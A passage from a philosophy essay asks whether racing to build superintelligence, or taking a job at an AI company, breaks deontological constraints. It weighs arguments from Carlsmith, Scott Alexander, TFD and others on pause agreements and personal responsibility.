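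The industry's history is not encouraging. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. Each new company could say it was the safer one, but each also added a competitor to the race.

Saunders offers some tests for people who think they have to race. They should find out how close their rivals really are, write down in advance when they would stop, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiating or hiring away the rival's scientists. He hopes that in the 1940s he would have followed the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb.

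Alternatives matter even more under a constraint than in ordinary planning. You may not fire at Ines with the safer revolver if you could call the police instead. For AI, the obvious alternative is an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until it is much safer. Carlsmith supports one, although he worries that it could concentrate power. *An International Agreement* describes what such a treaty might contain and expects it could delay superintelligence for decades. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their systems from theft, partly because a stolen superintelligence would leave them unable to slow down. According to Jack Clark, about 1,337 people at AI companies, including the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, have asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

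Until such an agreement exists, there is some reason to stay in the race. Carlsmith argues that a company with a leading system can study its dangers directly, publish what it finds, set an example for the industry and tell governments when to worry. It could also support a pause more credibly than an outsider. Some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so a company that left the race in the hope that they would follow might only lose its influence. But this argument supports only a company that uses its position in those ways, and Carlsmith admits being wary of relying on Anthropic to do so when it would seriously damage the business.

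### Working for an AI company

The same disagreement divides people who worry about AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible companies win, while others want to pause or ban the research. Scott Alexander writes in *What Deontological Bars?* that each side is a little afraid that the other is breaking a "deontological bar", his term for a constraint. If one company's product has a 90 per cent chance of ending the world and another's has an 80 per cent chance of a similar disaster, supporting the second seems like endorsing evil. He mentions a Twitter poll on whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you expected to be only 90 per cent as brutal as the other guards.

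The best general account of such bars Alexander can find is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule against it has already broken down and you would be keeping it while your enemy broke it. This exception lets Ukraine keep an army, even though the world would be better if nobody had one. He thinks any norm against supporting AI companies has thoroughly broken down, since they already have tens of thousands of employees. He doesn't see any group that is holding back and would be betrayed if someone joined the most responsible company. He concludes that supporters of these companies aren't breaking a bar at present, and neither are campaigners for a pause, whose critics fear that mass protest will attract violent people.

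As Alexander notices, the same reasoning would let you take the job at the camp. This is a serious problem for his account, which bases constraints on which rules other people follow. The prisoners still have a claim not to be beaten even if the other guards ignore it. All three of the usual rationales avoid this result.

The camp is also a poor comparison for most jobs at an AI company. The guard is certain to beat people and does it on purpose, while the AI worker contributes to something that might kill people and hopes that it won't. The guard is closer to someone who agrees to play on the sixth stranger than to someone who drives a police car too fast. Even so, a side effect with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone would need an extraordinary justification. The only one available here is that each person's chance of survival would double, from 10 to 20 per cent, and that holds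 only if the worse company would otherwise have succeeded.

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply by someone writing as TFD, argues that whether you break a deontological bar depends on what you believe. Working for an AI company might be wrong for people who think it is likely to cause great harm. But if you think your friend at the company is mistaken about the danger, TFD argues, you should say that instead of accusing her of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share your beliefs. When a commenter answered that "thou shalt not kill" is valuable because it is short and clear, TFD pointed out that drivers constantly risk killing people and hardly anybody thinks the rule forbids driving.

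TFD is right that a constraint can't depend on facts the agent had no way of knowing. But belief is too lenient a standard, as it was when Allie decided that a human cry in central London came from a bushbaby. An engineer who has never looked into the warnings may sincerely believe that her work is safe, but that doesn't settle whether she may do it. TFD also moves between believing that harm is likely and intending it, though a worker can expect a serious danger without wanting anyone to be harmed.

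The heads of these companies can't say they didn't know about the risk. Häggström notes that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Carlsmith knows about the danger too, and says that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the fact that the company might help cause human extinction. By TFD's standard, acknowledging this makes him a clearer candidate for violating the prohibition than a colleague who has never thought about it. He considers whether working for a company that does more harm than good can be permissible. He has a fairly strong intuition that it is for some people working on safety, but he doesn't try to prove it.

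The intuition is easier to defend if we look at what each person does. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help decide how its model, Claude, should behave. If that makes a catastrophe less likely, he is more like a mechanic who offers to fix Leon's brakes than like Leon. But he accepts that people who join an organization usually strengthen whatever it is already doing, and a mechanic's repairs might just encourage Leon to drive faster. An engineer who makes the models more powerful helps create the danger. She needs the argument about the more reckless developer, which fails if her company only adds its own risk without reducing the risk from that developer.
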